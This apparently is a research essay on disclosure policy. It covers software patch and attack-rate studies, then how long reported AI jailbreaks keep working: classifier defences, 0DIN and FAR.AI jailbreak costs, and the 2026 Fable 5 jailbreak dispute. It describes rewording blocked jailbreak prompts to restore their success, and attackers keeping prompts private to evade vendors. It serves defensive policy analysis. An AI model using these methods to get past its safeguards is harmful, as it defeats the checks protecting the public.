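The main study of patch speed is by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), who used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. If a patch would otherwise take 200 days on average, and the daily chance of a patch is constant, publication would cut that to about 80 days.

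That effect is large, but much smaller than the one assumed in the model's optimistic rows. At 50 attacks a day, 80 days of public exposure would mean 4,000 attacks. On this estimate, immediate publication reduces total attacks only if it multiplies the daily attack rate by less than about 2.5.

The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the researchers' data from 2001 to 2003 as a survival curve, which shows the share of flaws that remain unfixed over time. The curve went against the popular belief that publicity gets patches out faster. This doesn't necessarily contradict the study, because the curve doesn't adjust for differences between flaws. If people mostly publish minor flaws, which vendors leave until last, published flaws will take longer to fix even if publicity speeds up each fix. The study's statistical model can adjust for recorded differences such as severity,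 but not for unrecorded ones.

More recent figures come from Project Zero, which reported 376 flaws under its 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021. Vendors fixed 351 of them and declined to fix 14, according to the security company PortSwigger. Schoen (2022), writing for Project Zero, reported that fixes took 61 days on average and that vendors exceeded both the deadline and the grace period about 5% of the time. Linux developers were the fastest, averaging 25 days, and Oracle was the slowest, averaging 109 days, though it had only seven flaws.

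The average time vendors took to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days to 52 days in 2021, according to a summary quoted by Schneier in *Vendors are Fixing Security Flaws Faster*. Only one flaw missed its final deadline that year, but 14% needed the grace period.

Schoen cautioned that vendors may handle Project Zero's reports faster than other people's, partly because they know the team will publish. The figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary reports, but supporters of deadlines would expect vendors to move faster when they know a report will be published. Project Zero's reputation for accurate reports also helps, so the deadline may not account for all of the speed.

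If vendors fix 95% of flaws on day 80 and the remaining 5%, matching the overrun rate, some time after day 90, the average stays below 200 attacks per flaw as long as the late fixes are less than about 48 days late. With these invented attack rates, a deadline can therefore still reduce attacks when vendors miss it for a few flaws, provided they would have taken 200 days without one.

### How many attacks follow publication

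The comparison also depends on how much publication raises the attack rate. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured this with 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so almost all the network traffic they receive is suspicious. They picked 328 known flaws at random and checked the honeypots' traffic for signatures of attacks on each one, over nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. During each period a flaw was either secret, published without a patch, or patched.

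The simplest analysis compared the change in attacks on a flaw after publication with the change for flaws that were still secret. Publication added 0.74 attacks a day on each honeypot, and patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. In a regression that allowed for fixed differences between flaws, publication added only about 0.11 attacks a day, and patching added another 0.17 instead of reducing attacks.

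A third analysis accounted for how long each flaw had been public or patched. It found that attacks surged after publication and then faded, and that a published flaw drew far fewer attacks once the patch was out. All three methods show that publication increases attacks, but they give different results on how much it does so and whether a patch helps.

Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few popular ones have a large influence on the averages. Secret flaws received 0.55 attacks a day on each honeypot. If publication adds between 0.11 and 0.74 to that, the attack rate rises by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.3. The top of that range is just below 2.5, the factor at which immediate publication starts to cause more attacks overall. This is about the most favourable evidence for full disclosure, but the baseline is unreliable because the average for secret flaws depends heavily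 on one week in 2002.

Attackers who scan the whole internet will find honeypots, but a spy who wants one company's designs won't. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that their data may contain too many trivial attacks and too few sophisticated ones, and that they counted attempted attacks rather than the damage attacks caused.

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied attacks on real computers. They worked at the antivirus company Symantec, which had records of the program files that consenting customers had downloaded on 11 million machines. When Symantec later identified a file as malicious and linked it to a particular flaw, Bilge and Dumitras searched the old records for the file's first appearance. If it appeared before the flaw became public, attackers must have already known about the flaw.

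The study found 18 flaws from 2008 to 2011 that attackers had exploited before the flaws became public. Nobody had previously reported these early attacks for 11 of them. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and in one case for 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, they affected fewer than 1,000 of the machines in the study. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

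Even the bottom of that range is close to the 2.5 break-even point, and the rest is far above it. For flaws like these, faster patching could not plausibly make up for the extra attacks. But the increase is probably overstated, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, when the antivirus software could recognise the attacks.

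The sample is also limited to flaws that attackers had found first and were using in files that Symantec could trace. The method missed 24 early-exploited flaws that Symantec's analysts had reported, mostly because the malicious files changed from copy to copy, so the researchers couldn't match them across Symantec's two sets of records. The pattern of exploitation may be quite different for a flaw that a researcher finds and publishes before any criminal knows about it.

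The vendor may have known nothing about the flaw for most of the 312 days, so the figure doesn't measure the length of an embargo. Bilge and Dumitras could rarely tell when a vendor had learned of a flaw. The figure does show that secrecy can be dangerous when only attackers know about a flaw. The Conficker worm, for example, infected about 370,000 of the machines before anyone disclosed the flaw it used. A researcher who reported that flaw earlier would have helped under almost any disclosure policy.

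### When attacks start and stop

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) offers the most direct comparison of disclosure policies. It examines 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, all clients of one security company. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary. For each flaw, the researchers knew whether the finder had published it at once or used a limited process that warned the vendor first. They used statistical models of how attacks spread from firm to firm, how soon each firm was first attacked and how many attacks there were in total.

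After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more firms. They also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same under both policies. An earlier paper on the same 960 firms, Ransbotham and Mitra's *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), had found a slight decrease in the total.

In the model, this happens when publication makes attacks more frequent and shortens the attack period by the same factor. For example, one attack a day for 200 days and five a day for 40 days both total 200 attacks. The best evidence on software therefore suggests that publishing immediately shortens exploitation without reducing the number of attacks.

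The alerts record attempted attacks, so two policies with equal totals could still lead to different numbers of successful break-ins. An attack in the first week is more likely to hit an unprotected machine than one six months later. Full disclosure also spread the attacks over more firms, and a small firm without security staff would probably suffer more from an early attack than a bank would.

In an article for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham argue that attackers gave up sooner because firms had protected themselves sooner. They therefore don't conclude from the study that limited disclosure is better. Their explanation is reasonable, but the alerts show only when attackers stopped, and attackers may also have moved on to newer flaws. People who published at once may also have found different kinds of flaws, although the researchers controlled for each flaw's characteristics as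 recorded in a government database.

Full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately exploit these periods, when security staff are overstretched. If that still holds, immediate publication is riskier in 2026 than in 2006, because AI tools now keep the number of reported flaws high every month.

Attackers can keep exploiting a flaw after the vendor fixes it. At the end of the Symantec study, 58% of the antivirus signatures for the 18 flaws were still detecting attacks, in some cases more than three years after disclosure. In the honeypot study, attackers took 40 days on average to start using a flaw published without a patch, but 16 days when a patch came out with it. Arora and colleagues concluded that attackers learn how to exploit a flaw from its patch. An attacker can compare the old and new versions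 of a program to see what the vendor changed, and then attack people who haven't updated.

This is why Project Zero once waited 30 days after a fix before publishing details. The policy that Willis (2021) announced set a shorter deadline of seven days for flaws already under attack, and vendors could ask for three more days.

Under the model, the shorter deadline makes sense because secrecy protects users much less when attackers already know about the flaw. If attackers are already making 25 attacks a day and publication would double that to 50, keeping the flaw secret until a fix on day 80 allows 2,000 attacks. Publishing at once, with a fix ten days later, allows 500, and a fix on the seventh day of an embargo allows 175.

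### Whether attackers find the same flaws

An embargo is therefore safest when nobody else is likely to find the flaw. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), published by the research institute RAND, examined 207 flaws from 2002 to 2016 and checked how many had since become public. The flaws came from a private group that had built up a stock of secret flaws and ways to exploit them.

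About 5.7% of the group's flaws became public within a year. According to CyberScoop, the figure was 0.87% within 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. Slides for Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* warn that the rediscovery rate depends heavily on the time interval chosen, so a percentage quoted without an interval means little.

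Herr, Schneier and Morris reached a much higher estimate the same year in *Taking Stock*. In public records of more than 4,300 flaws, they found that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Google's Android operating system, the figure was about 20% within 90 days.

The two studies examined different sets of flaws. The group in the RAND study sold or used undisclosed flaws, so it had a reason to keep those that others were unlikely to find. Many bounty hunters search Android and web browsers with similar tools, which makes them more likely to find the same flaws. A researcher deciding how long to keep an Android flaw secret should probably give more weight to the higher figure.

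Neither study can count people who find a flaw and tell nobody. hboeck, a security blogger, objected that RAND's rediscovery rate could not be known from the available data, because the researchers would need to see every secret flaw held by everyone else. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study measures how often secret flaws become public, which is slightly different from what worries critics of secrecy. A spy agency that finds a flaw already in the group's stock will not announce it, so the true rate could be well above 5.7%.

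Even so, moderate rediscovery rates don't favour immediate publication. If no attacker knows about a flaw when it is reported, and it is fixed after a 90-day embargo, an attacker who finds it during the embargo will have it for 45 days on average, assuming rediscoveries are spread evenly. At one attack a day, RAND's rate gives an average of 0.4 attacks per flaw and the Android rate gives nine, even if every rediscoverer is an attacker. Immediate publication with a one-day fix gives 50 attacks.

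But the same rates are a strong argument against secrecy with no end date. At 5.7% a year, about a quarter of flaws would have a second finder within five years, and at 15% a year, more than half would. The longer a vendor asks a researcher to stay quiet while a flaw goes unfixed, the more likely it is that someone else has found it.

### From disclosure to attack in 2026

All of these studies predate AI systems that can find flaws and write working attack code. The Decoder reported in 2026 that AI could turn a patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes. The 16-day average in the honeypot study included the time attackers needed to do this by hand. If it takes half an hour, an attacker watching for patches can attack on the day of release, long before most companies have tested and installed the update.

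A flaw in Windchill and FlexPLM, which manufacturers and retailers use to manage their goods, shows how little time defenders may have. PTC, the software company that makes both products, disclosed the flaw on 17 June 2026 and released a fix the next day. According to SANS (2026), a security training organisation, Germany's federal cybersecurity office was by then warning companies of attacks, telephoning some of them at night. On 25 June the US cybersecurity agency gave federal bodies three days to deal with the flaw. Attackers were still installing remote-access tools on vulnerable systems on 29 June.

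In the model's best case, a one-day fix, there are 50 attacks and then none. Some of PTC's customers were still unprotected 11 days after the fix became available. The PTC case doesn't show that disclosure caused the attacks, because attackers may have known about the flaw before 17 June. There is also no sign that they used AI. One severe flaw can't show how fast attackers usually move, since news reports and emergency warnings concentrate on the worst cases.

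AI has increased the number of flaws awaiting repair. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (Simon, Silverstein and colleagues, 2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in important open-source software. By 22 May, only 97 of these, or about 1.6%, had a confirmed fix. Maintainers weren't responsible for the whole shortfall, because Anthropic was still passing on its findings at what it called a "relatively slow pace". But if the backlog grows faster than maintainers can clear it, fixes will take longer, and every policy in the disclosure model will allow more attacks.

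### The dispute over 90 days

AI has raised both attack rates in the model. It lets attackers find more flaws during an embargo, which raises *a* and makes secrecy less useful. It also lets them exploit a published flaw more quickly, which raises *b* and makes publishing before the fix more dangerous. People who want shorter embargoes emphasise the first effect, and people who want to keep flaws confidential emphasise the second.

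Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines in November 2026, mainly because they expect others to find the same flaws. The benefit depends on how often that happens. If no attacker knows about a flaw at first and the daily rate of rediscovery matches Android's, an average of nine attacks would occur before a fix on day 90, compared with one before a fix on day 30. A 30-day deadline would therefore prevent an average of eight attacks per flaw if the vendor met it.

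However, one day between publication and the fix adds about 50 attacks. If more than about one vendor in six missed the 30-day deadline by a day, the extra attacks would outnumber the eight prevented. Two-thirds of the reports that vendors closed in 2026 took longer than 30 days, so the deadline would cause more attacks than it prevented unless vendors became much faster.

The calculation is different if attackers already know about the flaw when the vendor learns of it. Fixing it on day 30 instead of day 90 then prevents 60 attacks, and missing the deadline by a day doesn't cancel the benefit. Himanshu Anand's online shop flaw, which 11 people reported in six weeks, may be closer to this case. Project Zero's position is strong if most flaws now have that many finders, but if Anand's flaw was exceptional, 90 days is still a sensible limit for most reports.

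The result also depends on the invented figure of 50 for how many times publication multiplies the attack rate. The honeypot study suggests that publication might only double the rate, in which case a missed deadline would do little harm. The Symantec study suggests that for some flaws the factor is in the thousands. Nobody has good estimates of the attack rate before or after publication for 2026, so any exact number of days is uncertain.

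Dropping the grace period is harder to defend than shortening the deadline. In the model, if a vendor needs 97 days, users face 97 attacks if Project Zero waits for the fix, but 440 if it publishes on day 90. In 2021, 14% of flaws needed that extra time. Project Zero may be right that a firm date saves it from endless negotiation, but holding to that date when a vendor is nearly ready exposes users to more attacks.

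Project Zero has a better case for ending the 30-day wait after a patch. Withholding the technical details now mainly keeps them from defenders, who could use them to check whether they have been attacked. Users who install updates slowly are at risk whether or not the details are published.

Some of the industry is moving towards more confidentiality. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation announced Akrites, a programme with one disclosure process and a shared response team for critical open-source software. According to its founding letter, quoted by SANS, success "will be measured in patch deployment, not publication". This is a useful goal because a patch protects nobody until someone installs it. The same month, a US executive order called for a clearing house to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, according to Simon and colleagues.

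Google and Anthropic help fund Akrites, although they have since shortened their own disclosure deadlines. Those deadlines are compatible with Akrites if it gets fixes out within 30 days. If a fix takes 60 days, the response team will want the flaw kept confidential when the company that reported it is due to publish. Akrites also has at least 18 backers, which makes leaks more likely.

Open-source developers had already argued at length about embargoes. On 24 May, the moderator of oss-security, a mailing list where they discuss flaws, proposed ending one such debate because the posts were becoming repetitive (Solar Designer, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026).

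Project Zero's move to a 60-day deadline in February 2027 should produce better evidence. Vendors met that limit for just under two-thirds of the 2026 reports they had closed by early November. If they meet it for nearly all of next year's reports, the shorter deadline will probably have made them work faster. If a third of the flaws become public without a fix, the vendors who warned that the change would expose unfixed flaws will have been right.

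## How long a reported jailbreak keeps working

A company that hosts its own AI model can fix a flaw without waiting for users to install a patch. A reported jailbreak can still work for months, either because the company does nothing or because its fix blocks only the reported prompt and attackers reword that prompt.

### What a vendor can change

| Response | Time to deploy | Cost to legitimate users |
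|---|---|---|
| Block the reported prompt | Minutes to hours | Almost none |
| Ban accounts | Minutes to hours | A wrongly banned customer loses all access |
| Limit a feature | Hours to days | Everyone who needs the feature loses it |
| Retrain a safety classifier | Days to weeks | The classifier refuses some harmless requests |
| Retrain the model | Months | The model may refuse more harmless requests |

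Piet, Chow and colleagues note in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. They retrained a separate classifier every week. Anthropic had a new classifier ready for Fable 5 within three weeks of the US export controls. The other times in the table are rough estimates.

An attacker can get around a blocked prompt by changing some words, though the block rarely affects innocent users because few people would type the same long paragraph by chance. Banning users stops only those the vendor has caught. Limiting a feature, such as file uploads, stops every variant that depends on it. Retraining can also stop some variants.

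Vendors can't make a classifier too strict, because it would refuse too many harmless requests. The weekly retrained classifier that Piet and colleagues built caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. At those rates, the classifier would block 997 jailbreaks and about 10,000 harmless requests a day. If the vendor accepted a 1% error rate to catch up to three more jailbreaks, the classifier would block about 100,000 harmless requests a day.

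Newer systems do better. The classifiers that Anthropic described in January 2026 refused 0.05% of real traffic, counting correct refusals. Their computing overhead was 3.5%, measured relative to the previous generation. Testers found no universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight target questions in even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

### Why variants survive

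A jailbreak prompt usually belongs to a family of prompts that exploit the same weakness in different words. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why it matters whether a repair covers the family or just one prompt. Suppose there are *N* possible attacks, the defender comes across them at random, and each repair stops only the attack just found. If all the attacks are equally common, the defender needs on average this many discoveries to stop them all:

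*N* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*)

If 100 attacks are equally common and each repair stops only one, a defender needs about 519 discoveries to stop them all, because most of the later discoveries repeat attacks already stopped. If the attacks form ten equally common families and each repair stops a whole family, the defender needs about 29.

In practice, some families of jailbreaks are more common than others. If attackers rarely use a family, the defender seldom sees an example and may not block it for a long time, however many prompts it contains. The calculation also assumes a finite list of attacks, but Google has suggested that a model might have infinitely many jailbreaks. If so, a vendor can never block them all, though it can make the next one harder to find.

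*What Victims Take Away* (2026) measured how much a repair helped in a game where players attacked one another's defences with prompt injections. After a successful attack, attacks from the same family worked against the victim 52% of the time until the victim changed the defence, and 22% of the time afterwards. If the victim made no change, later attacks from the family worked 55% of the time. The attackers hadn't simply become worse, because the same families succeeded against other players 25% of the time before the change and 26% after it.

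The change therefore made the player about as secure as other players, but more than one attack in five still worked. The before and after figures come partly from different breaches, so they don't compare the same defences before and after a repair. Many players also neglected their accounts, returning within a week after only 27% of the 12,531 breaches. A company with paid security staff should respond more often.

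### Jailbreaks in circulation in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the best early evidence on how long jailbreaks circulate. It covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, grouped into 131 families by similar wording. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in a small family over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared those in a larger family over 208 days. One highly effective prompt stayed online for more than 240 days.

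These figures show how long people shared a jailbreak, which may differ from how long it worked. People can keep sharing a broken prompt, or drop a working one for a better one. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective jailbreaks spread further and attract more variations, which would explain why the larger families lasted longer. Some sharing was also private. Members of some Discord groups asked one another not to post prompts publicly, so that vendors wouldn't notice them, and one family took 142 days to reach Reddit.

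After OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. An attacker could undo much of the update's effect with a few minutes of editing. The most effective prompts still worked 47.7% of the time, and when the researchers reworded them, the success rate rose to 51.7% with 1% of the words changed, 77.8% with 5% and 85.7% with 10%.

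The researchers had reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, but only the research group LMSYS had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted the paper. It is unclear whether the report influenced the update.

*JailbreakRadar* (2024) tested a set of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. Most of the attacks became less effective against GPT-3.5 after an update in February 2024, while results for GPT-4 were steadier. Vendors often improve safety training during updates without mentioning it in release notes, so outside studies like this one can show that a jailbreak has stopped working but not why.

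### Blocking a class of jailbreaks from a few examples

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues tested whether a vendor could wait for new jailbreaks to appear and then quickly block the whole class each belonged to. They took a few examples of each jailbreak, automatically generated many similar ones, and trained a safety classifier on the results. The classifier greatly reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, whether or not they resembled the examples. Refusals of harmless requests rose modestly.

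This result supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a few examples can be enough to block a class of jailbreaks, against Google's view that jailbreaks need long-term work. However, the researchers gave the classifier its examples, which a vendor would have to find. Reports from outsiders are one source, so a vendor that can block a class quickly has more to gain from accepting them. Anthropic has an interest in the approach because it helped fund one of the researchers and uses classifiers itself.

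Piet and colleagues measured how long a jailbreak-detecting classifier stays useful. They combined 3,900 jailbreaks with 19,650 harmless queries, all from February to December 2023, and trained a classifier on the first month of data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, because people had moved on to newer ones.

Retraining the classifier every week kept its miss rate at about 0.3%. The classifier trained on its own past decisions, so nobody had to label new examples. This worked because universal jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the classifier to recognise most new ones. This method fails when a completely new kind of attack appears, because the classifier may label the attack harmless and then train on that wrong label.

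To catch new kinds of attack, the researchers built a second system that tests whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to answer other harmful questions. It found some attacks that the weekly classifier missed, but it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests. It would be better suited to alerting a vendor's staff than to blocking requests automatically. Both results are probably optimistic, because the study assumed that attackers didn't know about the classifier or try to get around it.

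By 2026, at least one company was using a similar approach in a live product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small classifier that screens users' conversations while a second system looks for failures. When that system confirms a new jailbreak or a new type of harmful request, three AI agents update the classifier, which went through six rounds of updates. Its developers point out that most public tests of such classifiers don't change, so a good score may be weak evidence of how well a classifier handles newer attacks.

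Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. Developers don't routinely publish how long this takes, so outsiders can't tell how often a fix that could take days takes months.

### What 0DIN's tests show

Mozilla's 0DIN keeps testing old jailbreaks, so it is well placed to measure how long they last. Figueroa explains in *0DIN's Real-World Jailbreak Benchmark* (2025) that staff try each submitted jailbreak on every model the bounty covers, and pay for it if it scores 70% or more on at least one. They then turn it into an automated test and run it against the leading models every week. By July 2025 they had more than 450 such tests.

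0DIN advertises that the scanner it sells shows a 90-day trend in success rates. Its public reports list the affected models and their test scores but not how those scores changed afterwards, so the number of jailbreaks that become less effective within 90 days is not public. The subscriber catalogue, described in 0DIN's *Reports*, lists each jailbreak's highest and average scores.

Even if 0DIN published the trends, they would be poor evidence of disclosure's effect. Under terms updated in October 2026, 0DIN publishes a flaw in a model only after deciding that it no longer materially affects mainstream models. A jailbreak has therefore already become less effective by the time 0DIN publishes it, so publication can't have caused the decline. A private report to the vendor might have, but so might a routine model update. To tell which, 0DIN would need to compare jailbreaks it had reported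 with similar ones it had not.

0DIN can take months to publish a reported jailbreak. In three of its reports, the listed dates of disclosure and publication were 265, 214 and 123 days apart. These gaps don't measure how long each jailbreak worked, since 0DIN may not publish a report on the day the jailbreak stops working. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 92 public reports and 796 hidden ones, so about 10% were public. Some of the hidden jailbreaks may no longer work.

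In an older version of 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*, known jailbreaks succeeded 18.0% of the time on average across 22 models. In a newer version, they succeeded 7.2% of the time across 26 models. Much of this fall probably comes from a change in which models 0DIN counted. GPT-5.4 had the same result in both versions, with 492 successes in 1,385 tests, while two Meta models that had been the easiest to break, with rates of 62% and 46%, had dropped out of the top five.

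Results for a single model are more informative. After 29 scans of Claude 4.5 Haiku, 0DIN reported an average success rate of 14.63% and a score of 13.8%. If the score is the most recent result, known jailbreaks as a group had lost very little of their effect on that model. But 0DIN may have added new jailbreaks between scans, which could hide a decline in the old ones.

Fewer known jailbreaks seem to work on each new model a vendor releases. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew before 0DIN had finished testing it. If all 91 were among the earlier 130, 70% of the jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7 still worked on Opus 4.8. 0DIN sells tools for finding jailbreaks, so it benefits if customers believe old ones keep working, but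 its figures are fairly flattering to Anthropic's newer models.

### The cost of a replacement

Blocking one jailbreak achieves little if an attacker can quickly find another. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that, for some models, the time experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The institute's team had still broken the safeguards on every leading model it tested.

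Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have concentrated their safeguards on the most dangerous subjects, and Davies attributes the improvement to this kind of engineering work. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, measured the cost in money. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, recombined the parts automatically and tested several hundred thousand prompts on four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the two weakest models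 and none in the two strongest.

The last column of the table assumes that a vendor blocks one jailbreak a week and that each replacement costs the same to find.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Cost of weekly replacements for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | About $3,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 | Under $16,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,000 | Over $728,000 |
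| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000 | Over $728,000 |

A Grok jailbreak that worked in every subject FAR.AI tested cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. A fraud gang could easily afford to replace a Grok jailbreak every week. Few criminals could afford to replace a Fable 5 jailbreak that often, so they lose much more each time Anthropic blocks one.

The estimates apply to an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's automated tools. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that someone has since found one that gets the model to help with cyberattacks.

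0DIN's results for GPT-5.6 look much worse than FAR.AI's. In the older rankings, known jailbreaks worked on it 36% of the time. But 0DIN's public reports mostly concern illegal drugs and copyrighted text, while FAR.AI looked at weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI probably guards more closely against weapons and cyberattacks, which would fit the difference Davies found between biological misuse and other content. A vendor's fix may therefore make much more difference for one subject than for another, even in the same model.

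The speed of a fix also matters more when replacements are hard to find. Suppose an attacker starts looking for a new jailbreak as soon as the vendor blocks the old one. If each jailbreak lasts *L* hours and a replacement takes *R* hours to find, the attacker has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

*L* / (*L* + *R*)

If an attacker takes 10 minutes to replace a fixed jailbreak, they have a working one 99.9% of the time when the vendor takes a week to fix each jailbreak, and 99.3% when the vendor takes a day. If a replacement takes 7 hours, fixing each jailbreak in a day instead of a week reduces that share from 96% to 77%.

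This understates the benefit against most people, because 7 hours is how long an expert takes to find a replacement. An amateur might never find one, and each failed attempt gives the vendor another chance to notice and suspend the account. But it overstates the benefit against an attacker who keeps several jailbreaks in reserve and can switch to the next one immediately.

Attackers can also switch models. Someone whose Fable 5 jailbreak stops working may be able to do the same job with Grok for $58, unless the job needs abilities that only Fable 5 has. This limits what one vendor can achieve alone and is a good reason for vendors to share reports. FAR.AI thinks the less well-defended models could catch up, because every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already had a defence against.

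### Malicious use before and after disclosure

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared malicious use of a jailbreak before and after its disclosure. The debate over jailbreak embargoes therefore lacks evidence comparable to the honeypot and antivirus studies of software flaws. The prompt-injection game is probably the closest substitute, but it measured the effect of changing a defence, and its attackers were people playing a game.

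Attackers do use jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in attacks. These reports don't show whether the attackers found the jailbreaks themselves, bought them or copied published ones.

Vendors have most of the evidence needed to measure how long a reported jailbreak keeps working. A vendor could search its stored conversations for the jailbreak and its variants, then count how many accounts used them each day and how often the model gave a harmful answer. It could compare these counts with the dates of the report, the fix and any publication. If publication helps attackers, use should rise afterward. If the fix works, harmful answers should fall even if attempts continue.

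Staff would have to read a sample of the conversations with matching prompts, not just count them, to judge how many were malicious, because many people who paste in a famous jailbreak are curious or testing it. The vendor would also need to compare it with similar unpublished jailbreaks, since use might have risen anyway. The clearest cases would be jailbreaks fixed several weeks after publication.

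Outside researchers can't analyze vendors' traffic themselves. Piet and colleagues wanted to test their classifier on it, but privacy restrictions ruled that out, so they used archived copies of a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks. Vendors could avoid much of the privacy problem by doing the analysis internally and publishing only daily totals. They would still have to keep the relevant logs from before the jailbreak was reported, which may conflict with promises to delete users' conversations quickly.

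### Open-weight models

A developer can't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on a copy keeps working for as long as someone uses that copy. The developer can release a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to switch to it.

Open-weight models are also easier to jailbreak than closed ones, by a factor of about 15 according to Davies. At that ratio, a jailbreak that takes an expert 7 hours to find on a closed model would take about 28 minutes on an open one. 0DIN found that 62% of its known jailbreaks worked on Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 46% on Llama 4 Maverick, both open-weight models.

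A report can still protect people who use an open-weight model through a company's service, because the company can put its own classifier in front of the model and update the classifier when new jailbreaks appear. Piet and colleagues designed their classifier for defenders who can't change the model. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a classifier built on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. It has only 1.7 billion parameters, so a small company could probably afford to run something similar.

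Those companies need to hear about the jailbreak, but the developer may not know who they are. A public warning would reach them, but publishing the full prompt would also give it to people who run the model privately, and no later fix could stop it from working on their copies. For open-weight models, a reporter can therefore do the most good with the least risk by announcing the weakness publicly and sending the prompt only to the developer and to companies that can block it.

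## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

How a vendor responds to a jailbreak report depends on how dangerous it thinks the jailbreak is. Software companies have long rated the danger of flaws from 0 to 10 on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). AI companies had no agreed scale in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government reached opposite conclusions about the same jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

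### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June but limited Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations. Soon after, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator said he had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards on cyber and chemistry topics, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic rejected the claim. OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* (2026) explains that Pliny's method got around the model's refusals in conversation but left the separate safety classifiers working, and that nobody had verified any dangerous output. Pliny and Anthropic disagreed partly about what counts as a jailbreak, since a model that stops refusing is less dangerous if a classifier still blocks its worst answers.

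*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak separately that week and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon, and it makes the escalation look accidental. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that it was unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative, because a source told Politico that the government had asked for feedback. Either way, Anthropic had the report for at most about two days before the government heard of it, because the model was only two days old.

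At least five other companies had also called officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, refers to reports that researchers at several of these companies had also jailbroken the model.

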